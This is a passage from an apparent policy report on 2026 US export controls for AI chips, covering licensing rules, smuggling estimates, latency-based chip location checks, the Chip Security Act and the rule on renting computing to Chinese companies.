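BIS expected the rule to bring only about 100 more licence applications a year, but one application can cover many thousands of chips, so that figure is a poor guide to export volume. Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than 2 million H200s by January 2026, exceeding both the cap and Nvidia's stock of 700,000. China's government also had to approve the imports. Nvidia made about 250,000 more H200s, paused production in early March while it waited for Beijing's approval, and announced later that month that it would resume after getting approvals.

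### Five more countries

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on November 19, 2026. It uses "SI", for "super intelligence", instead of "AI" because an executive order changed the official term. BIS (2026) stated in its announcement that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. The rule formally repeals the Diffusion Rule and restores the earlier licence requirements for countries that BIS groups together over national-security, missile-technology and arms-embargo concerns. Its largest new part concerns data centres that rent computing to Chinese companies.

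The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. BIS judged that these countries present a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion", meaning chips sold there may end up elsewhere. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

Companies with an American parent are exempt if the seller reports the sale. An American cloud company can therefore keep building in Johor, Malaysia, while a local competitor has to wait for a licence. The reports will show BIS how many chips American companies are placing in the five countries, which it could not previously learn from licence applications.

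Within days, Nvidia told manufacturers to stop shipping servers with its chips to any of the five countries except Brazil, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. Dell and Supermicro told their buyers. It was unclear whether the halt was temporary. The rule requires a licence but does not ban sales, so the halt suggests that a licence requirement can stop more trade than the government intends, at least until companies know how BIS will handle applications.

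Further up the supply chain, the November rule removes some of the ways a foundry can rebut the presumption that an advanced logic chip is a controlled data-centre chip. This applies when the chip's designer, or the designer's ultimate parent, is in a country to which AI chip exports need a licence. TSMC responded by preparing to halt some orders for chips made with 16-nanometre or finer processes unless the customer gets an American licence, according to The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026). Chinese designers will mostly have to use 28- and 40-nanometre processes, which pack far fewer transistors into the same area, and will lose access to high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging.

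Since July 10, 2026, the government of the United Arab Emirates and approved companies there have been able to buy advanced chips without a licence, under a rule that BIS (2026) tied to a May 2025 cooperation agreement. Whether exports to a country need a licence evidently depends on diplomacy as well as the risk of diversion.

### Permits from other governments

A host country's law can help where American officials have no power to enforce their own. Since July 2025, Malaysia's trade ministry has required a permit and 30 days' notice to export high-performance American AI chips or move them through the country. Malaysian customs officers can therefore stop a shipment that an American agent could only ask about. The permit covers only the movement of chips, so a Chinese company can use chips in a Malaysian data centre over the internet without one.

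The November rule applied to Malaysia despite the Malaysian system, and Malaysian companies soon asked for clearer guidance on the rule (The Star, *Clearer US chip rules sought*, 2026). Singapore's government responded that it does "not condone" companies using their links with Singapore to get around other countries' laws (Ang, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*, 2026). This statement does not commit the government to enforcing American law, which a country may be reluctant to do when data centres are an important local industry.

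Taiwan has gone furthest, with its economics ministry planning to align its export rules with the American foreign direct product rule under a trade agreement with Washington (Chuang, 2026, *Taiwan eyes US FDPR alignment to block AI transshipment*). Since TSMC makes its best chips in Taiwan and many server makers are Taiwanese, the change would let Taiwanese officials and courts act directly against many of the companies that BIS can now reach only by threatening to cut off their American supplies.

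BIS has listed possible penalties for governments that do not cooperate, including import restrictions, further licence requirements and a lower status for their country in the American export control system.

### Two bills in Congress

BIS can loosen its chip rules as quickly as it can tighten them, and two pending bills would limit its ability to do so. One of them, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would let Congress review and block sales of advanced chips to China and other adversaries, much as it can with arms sales. IFP describes the bill as part of a bipartisan effort to put American chip buyers first. The bill would add a check on licences that BIS wants to grant, but it would not cover sales that need no licence.

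The MATCH Act would press allies, above all the Netherlands and Japan, to match American controls on chipmaking machines, and would extend American controls to their companies if they refused. Chinese chipmakers depend on these machines, so the bill could affect how quickly China replaces American chips.

### How much the licences cover

Chip licences give BIS strong control over where new leading chips go. BIS can stop a shipment of Nvidia chips to almost any country, and the foundry rules let it block most of the alternatives a Chinese designer could order from TSMC. Chinese orders for H200s, for example, have gone unfilled.

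Export licences give BIS almost no control over American developers, which export nothing when they buy or rent chips at home. IFP estimates that the United States has about 75% of the world's AI computing, so at most about a quarter needs to leave the country, and much of that goes to places where exports need no licence. The new reporting requirement does apply to an American developer that builds in Malaysia, but the report covers the chips, not the models.

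The computing figures used earlier for foreign customers of American clouds also give an estimate of the licences' coverage. The five American developers have 67% of the total, and the licences cover none of it. Computers inside China account for 22%, but about 7 points of this are smuggled chips, which BIS did not detect in time to stop the sales. The remaining 15% overstates the licences' coverage because it includes chips that China made itself and chips that American companies sold before BIS required a licence.

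A licence also gives BIS control over a chip only at the sale, unless it carries conditions that the agency can check later. A chip that reached China before BIS tightened its rules can go on training or running models for years. Nvidia's executives said in February 2026 that much of its six-year-old Ampere line was still sold out in the cloud.

### Chinese chips as replacements

Huawei, whose Ascend line is the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's chips, needs no licence from BIS to sell Ascend chips in China. BIS has claimed some authority over them, warning in May 2025 that using certain Ascend chips could break American export rules because their makers probably relied on American technology. Chinese developers still use Ascend chips despite the warning. DeepSeek said in December 2026 that Huawei's Ascend 950 already handles substantial live traffic for one of its models, V4.1 Flash.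 In the coverage formula, BIS can claim a 1 for the legal factor, but its ability to act inside China is close to 0.

China's output of AI chips is still small. If IFP's estimate is right, China could make chips equivalent to about 250,000 H200s in 2026, or little more than 1% of the computing that chip companies had sold worldwide by the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centres in China, had about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones use more energy for the same work.

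Opponents of the controls, including Nvidia, argue that they speed up this replacement. Nvidia's lead rests partly on software that developers have built on for years and would find hard to leave. A Chinese developer that cannot buy Nvidia chips has to switch anyway, and once it has adapted its code to Ascend, it has less reason to return. Its purchases also give Huawei money and engineering feedback for the next chip. Over time China could have a complete supply chain outside BIS's control and could sell its chips to other countries. DeepSeek's work with Ascend is the kind of change they predict. BIS's review policy makes some allowance for replacement. Under its supercomputer and chip-factory controls, BIS considers applications case by case if an uncontrolled foreign product does the same job.

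Supporters reply that Huawei already sells every chip it can make. If so, blocking Nvidia brings Huawei few extra sales, and allowing Nvidia adds to China's computing power without taking much business from Huawei. The orders for more than 2 million H200s fit this view, because Chinese companies would have had little need for them if they could get enough good chips at home. Beijing's delay in approving H200 imports also suggests that it will favour domestic chips whatever Washington allows.

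Much of the disagreement is over whether factory capacity or demand limits Huawei's sales. The 2026 figures favour supporters of controls, and the November foundry rule may strengthen their case for a while by sending more Chinese designers to the same few domestic factories. But these figures describe the present shortage, not how fast Chinese factories will expand. The software that developers write for Ascend during the shortage will also remain after it ends.

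## Tracking where exported chips are

Once an exporter has sold a chip abroad, BIS mostly depends on the seller and the buyer to report where it is. A server maker can have correct papers for a shipment to Kuala Lumpur, and a month later the same servers can be running in Shenzhen without BIS knowing. Tracking would let BIS or the seller check where the chips are. In the coverage formula, it would raise only the third factor, the fraction of activity the authority can see and act on, for chips that export law already covers. It would not bring any new companies under the law.

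### How many restricted chips reach China

The best-known early estimate comes from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, which used indirect evidence to estimate that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. In 2025 the Financial Times used sales contracts and company documents to trace $1 billion of Nvidia chips that reached China in the three months after the Trump administration tightened its controls, according to Engadget's *$1 billion of NVIDIA AI chips were reportedly sold in China*.

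The range used earlier, 290,000 to 1.6 million H100 equivalents through 2025, is the 90% confidence range in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). The low end is close to the documented total, since the diverted or missing chips in indictments and press investigations add up to nearly 300,000 H100 equivalents. The rest of the range allows for undetected smuggling.

Customs records are another way to check where chips went. Juniewicz found in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smugglers have more reason to mislead Malaysian customs than Chinese customs, since China does not generally forbid the import.

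*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an analysis for the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, applied the same idea to Taiwan. China reports 75 times more server imports from Taiwan than Taiwan says it ships there. Part of the gap is innocent, because China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where they go next. The customs category also includes ordinary servers, which need no licence. The analysts used prices to tell AI servers from ordinary ones. Servers reaching China from Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, a price only AI servers reach. The analysts put the value of these shipments at $11 billion or more in 2026. At $400,000 for a server with eight chips, that would be about 220,000 chips.

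SemiAnalysis's headline figure is larger. *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel, Doug and colleagues, 2026) states that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China, but gives no upper limit. The figure comes from the firm's own model of where every AI chip goes, and outsiders can't easily check it because SemiAnalysis sells access to the model. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs* converted the figure to 1.5 million chips at one kilowatt each, which leaves out most of the power for cooling and networking. At a more realistic 1.4 kilowatts for an H200, 1.5 gigawatts is about 1.1 million chips. If the chips were all B200s, at 2 kilowatts each, it would be 750,000 chips with the computing power of about 1.7 million H100s. Those results fall in the upper part of Epoch AI's range or just above it, which is plausible because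 SemiAnalysis's count covers almost a year more.

The trade data are more trustworthy than the 1.5-gigawatt figure because anyone can look them up, and even they suggest that more chips are smuggled than exported under license. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that only about 40,000 H200s have entered mainland China since the United States agreed in December 2025 to allow them. The customs records for 2026 imply 220,000 chips, more than five times as many.

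### Two cases

In March 2026 American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro with smuggling AI servers to China. A little-known firm in Bangkok reportedly received at least $2.5 billion worth. Grunewald points out that those servers would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, and Thailand has only a few hundred megawatts in total. By July an Nvidia employee had also been implicated (Martindale, 2026, *Nvidia employee implicated in escalating Supermicro smuggling scandal*). The charges are still unproven, but if they are right, a seller could have spotted the problem before shipping by asking where the customer planned to run the servers.

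The Megaspeed case is harder to judge. Megaspeed, a cloud company registered in Singapore with close ties to China, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025. They were worth at least $4.6 billion, while other reports describe $12 billion of deals. In late 2025 the US government asked Nvidia to audit the company. Nvidia found about 86,000 chips and could not find the other 50,000. Nvidia told officials it had visited eight data-centre operators, but two of them said they did not have Megaspeed's servers.

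Nvidia later reported that it had visited more Megaspeed warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips, but it didn't say how many were there. Megaspeed denies smuggling. The later visits don't settle the question, because a count in 2026 can't show where a chip was in 2025. A dated record of each chip's location might have settled it.

According to Grunewald, most of the alleged cases involve an obscure company that orders far more chips than it has any clear use for and gets them anyway. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, lists university purchases and transshipment through Southeast Asia among the active smuggling routes. *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* (Nash, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department has recently restricted seven Asian firms while federal investigators look into rerouted chips. Such restrictions come after the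 chips have moved, and a smuggler can set up another company.

### How a chip can show where it is

Location verification relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. Someone can make a chip look farther away than it is by delaying its answer, but nobody can make it look closer. A check goes like this:

1. The manufacturer stores a secret key inside the chip, where the owner can't read it, and keeps a matching public key. Nvidia has built such keys into its main data-centre chips since the H100.
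2. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number that it has never used before, and starts a clock.
3. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends the signature back.
4. The server stops the clock and uses the public key to confirm that this particular chip produced the signature. Since the number was new, nobody could have prepared the answer in advance.
5. The server repeats the exchange and keeps the shortest time, because congestion on the network can only add delay.
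6. The server converts that time into a distance.

The conversion is simple:

Maximum distance = round-trip time × signal speed ÷ 2

Light travels about 200 km per millisecond in glass fibre, roughly two-thirds of its speed in empty space. If the chip's reply arrives 5 milliseconds after the server sends its request, the signal has covered at most 1,000 km there and back, so the chip is within 500 km of the server. It is usually much closer, since cables don't run in straight lines and the chip needs time to sign its reply. If signing took 10 milliseconds, it would add 1,000 km to the maximum distance calculated this way.

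Suppose the operator of a data centre in Johor, Malaysia, reports having 1,000 chips there, and the trusted server is across the strait in Singapore. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a signal's round trip to a chip there would take at least 26 milliseconds by fibre. Even by radio, which travels at nearly the speed of light, it would take about 17. A reply within 5 milliseconds therefore rules out Shenzhen and the rest of China.

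The same reply to a server in Hanoi would not rule out that the chip is in China, because the Chinese city of Nanning is about 320 km away, well inside the 500 km circle. The server would need a reply within about 3 milliseconds to rule out Nanning, and an even faster one to rule out everywhere across the border. Using several servers in different directions can also help, because the chip has to be in the area where all their circles overlap.

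A smuggler gains nothing by relaying the server's question to a chip in China, because the relay adds delay. But a smuggler who stole a chip's key could have an accomplice in Johor sign for a chip in Shanghai, so the check depends on keeping the keys secure. The simplest way to defeat it is to leave the chip unplugged or offline. A chip that doesn't respond hasn't necessarily been smuggled, since it may be broken, stored in a warehouse or running in a network that its owner has deliberately cut off. Someone has to decide how long a chip can go without responding before an official asks about it.

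### What a location check leaves out

A valid reply shows that a chip was within a certain distance of a server at one moment. It does not show who owns the chip, who is logged in to it, or whether that person is training a model or running a shop's chatbot. Megaspeed rented chips in Southeast Asia to Alibaba and other Chinese companies, and those chips would have passed every location check. Such rentals are generally legal if neither the chips' owner nor its ultimate parent is headquartered in China.

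A physical inspector can learn more by walking through a data centre, counting the servers, reading the customer contracts and asking the staff who uses them. But the inspector needs the owner's permission and often the host government's, and can't be everywhere. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a post by a blogger without legal training, argues that inspectors have to arrive at random or at very short notice, as in nuclear inspections, or the owner can move things first. Serial numbers on the hardware are also weak evidence, because repair shops in China salvage components from dead boards and modify them by hand, according to GamersNexus' *The NVIDIA AI GPU Black Market* (2025). A key inside the processor is better evidence because it stays with the processor.

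Nvidia has offered an optional program that data-centre owners can install to monitor their chips, including roughly where they are. Such a program can also record temperature, workload and faults, and it costs little to run on a million chips. But the customer decides whether to install it, and a smuggler would not. It helps enforcement only if sellers require it for warranties, repairs or further orders, or if a law requires it.

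A cheap approach would be to check chips automatically and send inspectors to look for only the few that don't respond. In the Megaspeed audit, Nvidia's staff had to look for all 136,000 chips.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would make some check of this kind a condition of exporting AI chips. Bill Huizenga, a Republican congressman from Michigan, introduced it, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced it on March 26, 2026, according to the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026). In June, Huizenga submitted a full text of the act as an amendment to the House's annual defence bill (*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026).

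The June text covers only those chips and computers on the control list that are meant for data centres. Within a year of the act becoming law, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for every such product exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to allow reliable checks on whether the product has gone illegally to a country under an American arms embargo, or to another country that Commerce names. This test is looser than checking whether the chip is at its declared address, so a chip moved from Malaysia to Thailand without permission could pass.

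Location verification by a "trusted landmark server" is one mechanism that would count. Commerce could also accept periodic on-site audits, or periodic statements from a company with American headquarters that it still controls all its chips. It could vary the requirements by region and company, so Microsoft might sign a statement for its Malaysian data centre while a local competitor's chips had to answer pings from a landmark server.

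If the President signed the act at the end of December 2026, the deadlines would fall as follows:

| Latest date | What Commerce must do or may do |
|---|---|
| July 2027 | Report to Congress on which mechanisms it plans to require |
| September 2027 | Propose regulations |
| December 2027 | Issue the final rule and begin requiring a mechanism |
| December 2028 | Assess whether stronger mechanisms are needed |
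| December 2030 | Require stronger mechanisms, if that assessment supports them |

Rehman notes that a version from May 2025 had shorter deadlines and assumes that the chip industry lobbied to lengthen them. The central duty also weakened between March and June. The committee's version called for verification "to the maximum extent practicable", while the June text requires it to the extent consistent with Commerce's recommendations, so if Commerce recommended little, it would have little to enforce.

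Some of the act's powers go beyond the mechanism. Commerce could keep a record of each exported product's location and current user, and could require designers, sellers, shippers and others to supply the information. The final rule might also require companies to tell BIS when a check fails or when someone has tampered with a chip. Violating the act would count as violating the main export control statute and carry the same penalties.

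The act would not direct Commerce to require kill switches (which would let someone disable a chip remotely), geofencing (which would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area), or location checks that need physical changes to hardware. But it would not ban Commerce from requiring them, and it would preserve whatever powers Commerce has under other laws. Commerce could also waive the act's requirements if foreign chips outside the rule became a serious competitive threat and its other powers had not solved the problem. It would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative justification.

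The act's best chance of passing is the annual defence bill, which Congress has enacted every year for more than half a century. In July 2026 Senate leaders planned to add it to that bill, along with the AI OVERWATCH and MATCH Acts, according to *Tech* (2026), a news item on Senator Jim Banks's website. In November Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, admitted to an affair with a senior Megaspeed executive whom American officials suspect of spying for China. Lawmakers said this made new chip laws more likely, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia spy allegations likely to spur laws to tighten China’s access* (2026).

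On December 3, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott backed the chip measures for the first time (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). His was the last approval negotiators needed to attach three chip bills to the defense bill, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). Negotiators had not published the final text by December 4, so the Chip Security Act was not yet law and its wording could still change.

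### Objections and replies

One objection is that tracking creates new security holes. Hackers could attack a chip feature that responds to outside requests, and Commerce's record of every exported AI chip and its user would be a valuable target for spies. Supporters can answer that a location check needs only a short signed reply and no access to the customer's data. The June text also directs Commerce to prioritize confidentiality and cybersecurity when it considers stronger mechanisms. This addresses the concern about location checks, but the record would still be a risk because of what it contains, however well the chips are protected.

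Industry groups worry about lost sales. *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (Tiahrt, 2026), by a former Republican congressman, argues for leaving chip measures out of the defence bill to avoid harming the American chip industry. A buyer in Indonesia who dislikes being tracked might look for a supplier that doesn't track its chips, but hardly any exist at present. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and to trail it by three to four years in chip performance through 2030. Under the June text, Commerce could also recommend looser export rules for chips that carry the mechanisms. An honest Malaysian company that now waits for a licence might be better off accepting location pings in return for looser rules.

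The third objection concerns Chinese suspicion of hidden controls. Before Congress had passed anything, China's internet regulator had labelled some American graphics chips a security risk and asked about "backdoors" (hidden ways in). When the Senate's plan became public, Beijing denounced the bills as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Supporters point to the clause on kill switches, but it leaves Commerce's other powers unchanged. Nvidia could do more to reassure buyers by letting outsiders inspect the software. The suspicion would mainly affect licensed sales to China, which have been small so far, and some supporters of the act would not mind losing them.

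### Which chips tracking would cover

The duty in the June text takes effect when a chip crosses a border or changes hands abroad, so whether a chip is covered depends on its age, location and owner.

| Chip | Would the act's duty apply? |
|---|---|
| Sold to a Malaysian company after the final rule | Yes |
| Sent by an American cloud company to its own Malaysian site after the final rule | Yes, though a signed statement might be enough |
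| Already in Malaysia and staying with the same user | No |
| Already in Malaysia, then resold to another Malaysian company | Yes, as a transfer within a foreign country |
| Already smuggled into China | Only if it moves again, and nobody would report that |
| Bought for use in Texas and kept there | No |
| Bought in Texas, then smuggled abroad | Yes, but the smuggler would ignore it |
| Made by Huawei and used in China | Not in practice |

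The gap for installed chips may close quickly. If the computing power that chip companies sell doubled every year, each year's sales would add about as much as all earlier years combined. Chips sold before the final rule would then make up about half of the total computing power sold after one year and a quarter after two. Each year of delay, however, would let about as much untracked computing power go abroad as all the years before it. Commerce could also extend checks to older chips through a software update, at least from the H100 onwards, but owners who don't move their chips would have no duty to install it.

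Like export licensing, tracking can never cover chips that stay in the United States, where American developers do most of their computing. Anthropic or Google would have a tracking duty for chips they put abroad, but a check would confirm only that the chips had not gone to an embargoed country. Tracking therefore adds almost nothing to oversight of American developers.

The possible gain in coverage is larger for Chinese developers but still limited. If BIS had tracked and stopped every smuggled chip in Epoch AI's central estimate, the licences' coverage would have been about seven percentage points higher. The act would not recover those chips, which are already in China.

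The act would also do little to track chips that are bought in the United States and then smuggled abroad. Nanos and colleagues at SemiAnalysis believe that the United States is the largest source of chips smuggled to China. A chip sold to an American buyer would not need a security mechanism at the time of sale, and a smuggler would not add one before taking it out of the country. If they are right, the act would mostly track the chips of companies that had asked for permission to export. Nvidia and AMD could close this gap by building the check into the standard software of every data-centre chip, including those sold in the United States, but the June text does not require them to.

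## Rules for companies that rent out computing power

A location check can't show who is using a chip over the internet. Large cloud companies such as Amazon rent out computing power this way, as do many smaller data-centre operators across Asia. Until November 2026, American export law barely restricted them from renting it to Chinese companies.

The United States has tried two ways of overseeing companies that rent out computing power. In January 2024, BIS proposed making American cloud companies identify their foreign customers and report those customers' largest training runs, but it never finished the rule. Since November 19, 2026, BIS has required a licence for chips going to data centres that supply large amounts of computing to Chinese companies.

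### Why renting did not count as exporting

Export law controls the transfer of goods, software and technology from one place or person to another. Someone who rents a chip sends in data and a program and gets results back, while the chip stays where it is. BIS concluded in January 2009 that export rules did not apply to companies that rent out computing capacity this way, and reaffirmed that view in 2014, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS also concluded that a foreign customer could use software on an American server without a licence, provided that the customer could not download it.

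The chip controls of October 2022 stopped a company in Beijing from buying an H100 but not from renting thousands of them in another country. Such rentals were legal, but by August 2026 BIS's enforcement staff were listing the countries where Chinese companies rented Nvidia chips, according to The Next Web's *The US is mapping how China rents the Nvidia chips* (2026).

### The 2024 proposal: identify the customer

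The first design was a know-your-customer (KYC) rule, like the ones banks follow. It was originally aimed at hackers, who could rent American servers, launch attacks and disappear before investigators could identify them. In January 2021, President Trump used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act to order the Commerce Department to address this. President Biden's AI order of October 2023 added a duty to report foreign customers who trained powerful models, and the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) combined both orders in one proposed rule in January 2024.

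An American company renting out computing would have had to do the following:

- Collect each foreign customer's name, address, source of payment, email address, telephone number and internet addresses, and verify the customer's identity.
- Find out who controlled the customer or owned at least a quarter of it. An American company with a foreign owner of that kind would also have gone through the checks.
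- Certify to BIS every year that it was running these checks.
- Make sure that foreign companies reselling its services ran the same checks, and stop dealing with those that did not.

Providers would also have had to report a foreign customer's training run if they knew it could produce a large model useful for cyberattacks. The report would have been due within 15 days, or within 30 if the customer came through a foreign reseller. It would have included the expected amount of computing, the start and end dates, and how the customer protected the model's weights.

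BIS left the exact definition of a reportable model for later. Until then, Biden's order set the threshold at a run of more than 10²⁶ operations on a cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations per second. At full speed, such a cluster would take nearly 12 days to perform 10²⁶ operations. It would contain about 100,000 H100s if the calculation uses 16-bit numbers and about 50,000 if it uses 8-bit numbers, and the order did not specify which. Few foreign customers rented anything close to that in 2024, so BIS would have received many identity records and hardly any training reports.

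BIS took comments until the end of April 2024 and never issued a final rule. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, which removed the basis for the training reports. He left his own 2021 order in place, so BIS could still revive the identity checks.

The proposal applied only to American providers and their resellers. A Chinese company could have avoided it by renting from a Malaysian operator that had bought its own Nvidia servers.

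### The November 2026 rule: license the chips

The second design covers that operator because its coverage depends on the chips. Commerce had earlier shelved draft rules on renting, and was finally prompted to act in November, when Nvidia's chief executive resigned over his links to the cloud company Megaspeed. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) reported that the rule was Washington's first policy response to the scandal.

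Section 744.24 of the EAR requires a licence to export, re-export or transfer an advanced chip if the person doing so knows that it will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered there. The duty falls on whoever supplies the chip or changes its use, not on the Chinese customer. The rule is therefore narrower than some news reports suggest when they describe it as treating remote access as an export.

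A server maker in Taiwan could normally sell 2,000 H200s to an operator in Osaka without a licence, because Japan is not among the countries for which BIS requires one.

1. If the server maker knows that a company in Shanghai will rent 800 of the chips, it needs a licence before it ships them.
2. Under the EAR, "knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly probable, and BIS can infer it when a company deliberately avoids finding out. The server maker therefore has to ask who the operator's customers are and who owns them.
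3. If the Shanghai company signs its contract a year after an innocent sale, the operator needs the licence, even if it bought the chips second-hand and had nothing to do with the original export.
4. BIS reviews the application case by case. If the Shanghai company wanted to put the same chips in its own data centre in Osaka, BIS would start from a presumption of refusal.

A Chinese company still has a better chance of getting permission to rent chips abroad than to own them there. BIS said it adopted the rule because customers can use large amounts of computing power to train and run models for military and intelligence work. Case-by-case review lets it ask what each customer intends to do.

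The rule covers the chips in both bands of the control list, the computers that contain them, and related software and technology. Morrison Foerster points out that it has no exception for foreign products with only a small share of American parts, though the EAR often exempt such products.

BIS adds up the computing in "linked data centres", so an operator cannot stay under the limit simply by spreading a customer's work across buildings. Linked data centres share resources, balance work among themselves and copy data so that they run as one system. According to Morrison Foerster, operators with several sites should consider separating the computing they provide to Chinese customers from the rest.

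Descriptions of the rule differ on whose computing counts toward the limit. Morrison Foerster describes a total for "companies" with Chinese headquarters, while Wiley describes computing provided to "an entity". Ten start-ups renting 100 H100s each would together exceed the limit if BIS adds up all of a data centre's Chinese customers, but none would come close if it counts each customer separately.

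### What 12 million TPP amounts to

Dividing 12 million by a chip's TPP gives the number of chips an operator can provide before it needs a licence. The table uses each chip's speed without sparsity, as BIS does.

| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to exceed the limit | In servers or racks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 | The 95th eight-chip server |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | 574 | The 72nd eight-chip server |
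| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 | The 42nd eight-chip server |
| Nvidia Blackwell chips in a GB200 NVL72 rack | 40,000 | 301 | The fifth 72-chip rack |

The limit of 12 million TPP is low for a data centre. At the power figures used earlier, 758 H200s need about 1 megawatt and 334 B200s need about two-thirds of a megawatt. The limit is also more than 130 times smaller than the cluster in Biden's order, if both are measured with 16-bit numbers. Chips at the limit, running at full speed, would take more than four years to perform 10²⁶ operations. Under the 2024 proposal, BIS would have received reports of a few enormous training runs, whereas it must now approve much smaller rentals in advance.

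A customer below the limit can still train a useful model. DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model, released in December 2024, took 2.79 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 made for China with the same TPP. At that speed, 757 rented H100s would do that work in about five months. The reported total leaves out the experiments before the final run, which usually take more computing than the run itself. V3 was also two years old when the rule took effect, and matching the best newer models generally takes more computing.

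### Recommendation systems and existing customers

The licence requirement does not apply to commercial recommendation systems, which choose the videos or products a person sees. BIS considers them less of a threat to national security. Chinese internet companies use many AI chips for this purpose, so the exemption could cover a substantial part of the computing power they rent.

A rule based on how customers use rented chips will be hard to police because the same chip can recommend videos in the evening and train a language model overnight. An operator can usually measure how busy its chips are and how much data moves between them, and a long training run looks different from a stream of short requests. But to detect a change in use, the operator would have to collect those records and compare them with what the customer said, because the chip's location and ownership would not show it.

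BIS gave data centres that were already providing more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies until February 17, 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. Otherwise they may "face future export restrictions". BIS also gave sellers until December 21, 2026, to complete qualifying shipments that were on their way when the rule took effect, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of the chip research firm's work.

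The threat concerns future chips, and it may be effective. An operator that wants the next generation of Nvidia hardware has a strong reason to apply, but one that has finished expanding, or has a single Chinese customer paying for everything, has less to lose.

Wiley's account supports the operators in the dispute over whether rentals before November 2026 were legal. According to Wiley, American export controls did not bar such access before the rule.

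BIS has some basis for treating particular cases differently. In May 2025 it warned that a supplier could need a licence if it knew that rented chips would be used to train models for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. It could also argue that an operator that filled a building with chips for one Chinese customer had in effect transferred those chips to the customer. The 90-day period weakens any broader claim that ordinary rentals had always been illegal, because BIS would have had little reason to let them continue if it believed that.

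### Whether BIS has the power to do this

In August, The Next Web reported doubts about whether BIS could regulate cloud contracts, because Congress built the agency's powers around the movement of goods. The November rule mostly avoids the problem by attaching the duty to the chip. BIS has long required licences for otherwise uncontrolled goods when the seller knows they will go into a missile or a nuclear weapon, and a control on chips for a certain kind of data centre works the same way. BIS's existing powers therefore probably cover the rule for new shipments.

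BIS has a weaker case when the chip is already in place. The EAR define a transfer within a foreign country as a change in an item's end use or end user, so BIS can argue that a new contract with a Shanghai company is a transfer. An operator can reply that it remains the end user because it keeps the chips and sells only a service. The 2009 opinion, which BIS has narrowed but not withdrawn, supports the operator. If a customer was already renting before November 19, there may be no new transfer, which might explain why BIS threatened future supplies instead of imposing immediate penalties.

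The Remote Access Security Act would let the Commerce Department control remote access by foreign persons under the Export Control Reform Act, as it already can exports, re-exports and transfers. BIS could then regulate the rental of computing power itself, without having to show that a chip had moved or changed its use. The House passed the bill in January 2026, and Nanos and colleagues at SemiAnalysis still listed it among upcoming legislation in early December.

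The act would matter most for chips inside the United States. Sending a chip from a factory in Texas to a data centre in Virginia is not an export, so section 744.24 does not apply when a Chinese company rents it. The act would let BIS require a licence for that rental too, but BIS would still have to write a rule.

Without the act, the operators most likely to challenge BIS are the ones it penalises. Congress exempted export control decisions from most of the ordinary grounds on which companies sue federal agencies, so a Malaysian operator would find it hard to have the rule struck down in advance. It could dispute BIS's reading of "transfer" when defending itself in an enforcement case, but few companies that depend on American chips will want to try that.

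### How much Chinese companies rent

The best available total is the Russian trade report's figure of about 1 million H100 equivalents in 2026, which is a third of all the computing that Chinese companies use in the earlier estimates. Reports of individual deals show where some of it is:

- In Malaysia, large data centres from Johor to Senawang supply China's leading AI companies with Nvidia computing, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation that Parekh (2026) summarises in *AI: Threading the US/China Needle, Without Jensen*.
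- In Thailand, a White House official accused the Chinese developer Moonshot of using restricted chips remotely through an unnamed company.
- In Japan, the Financial Times reported in December 2025 that Tencent had obtained the use of most of about 15,000 Blackwell chips in Osaka, which a Japanese company owned. If they were all B200s, the whole site would have about 45 times the TPP limit.

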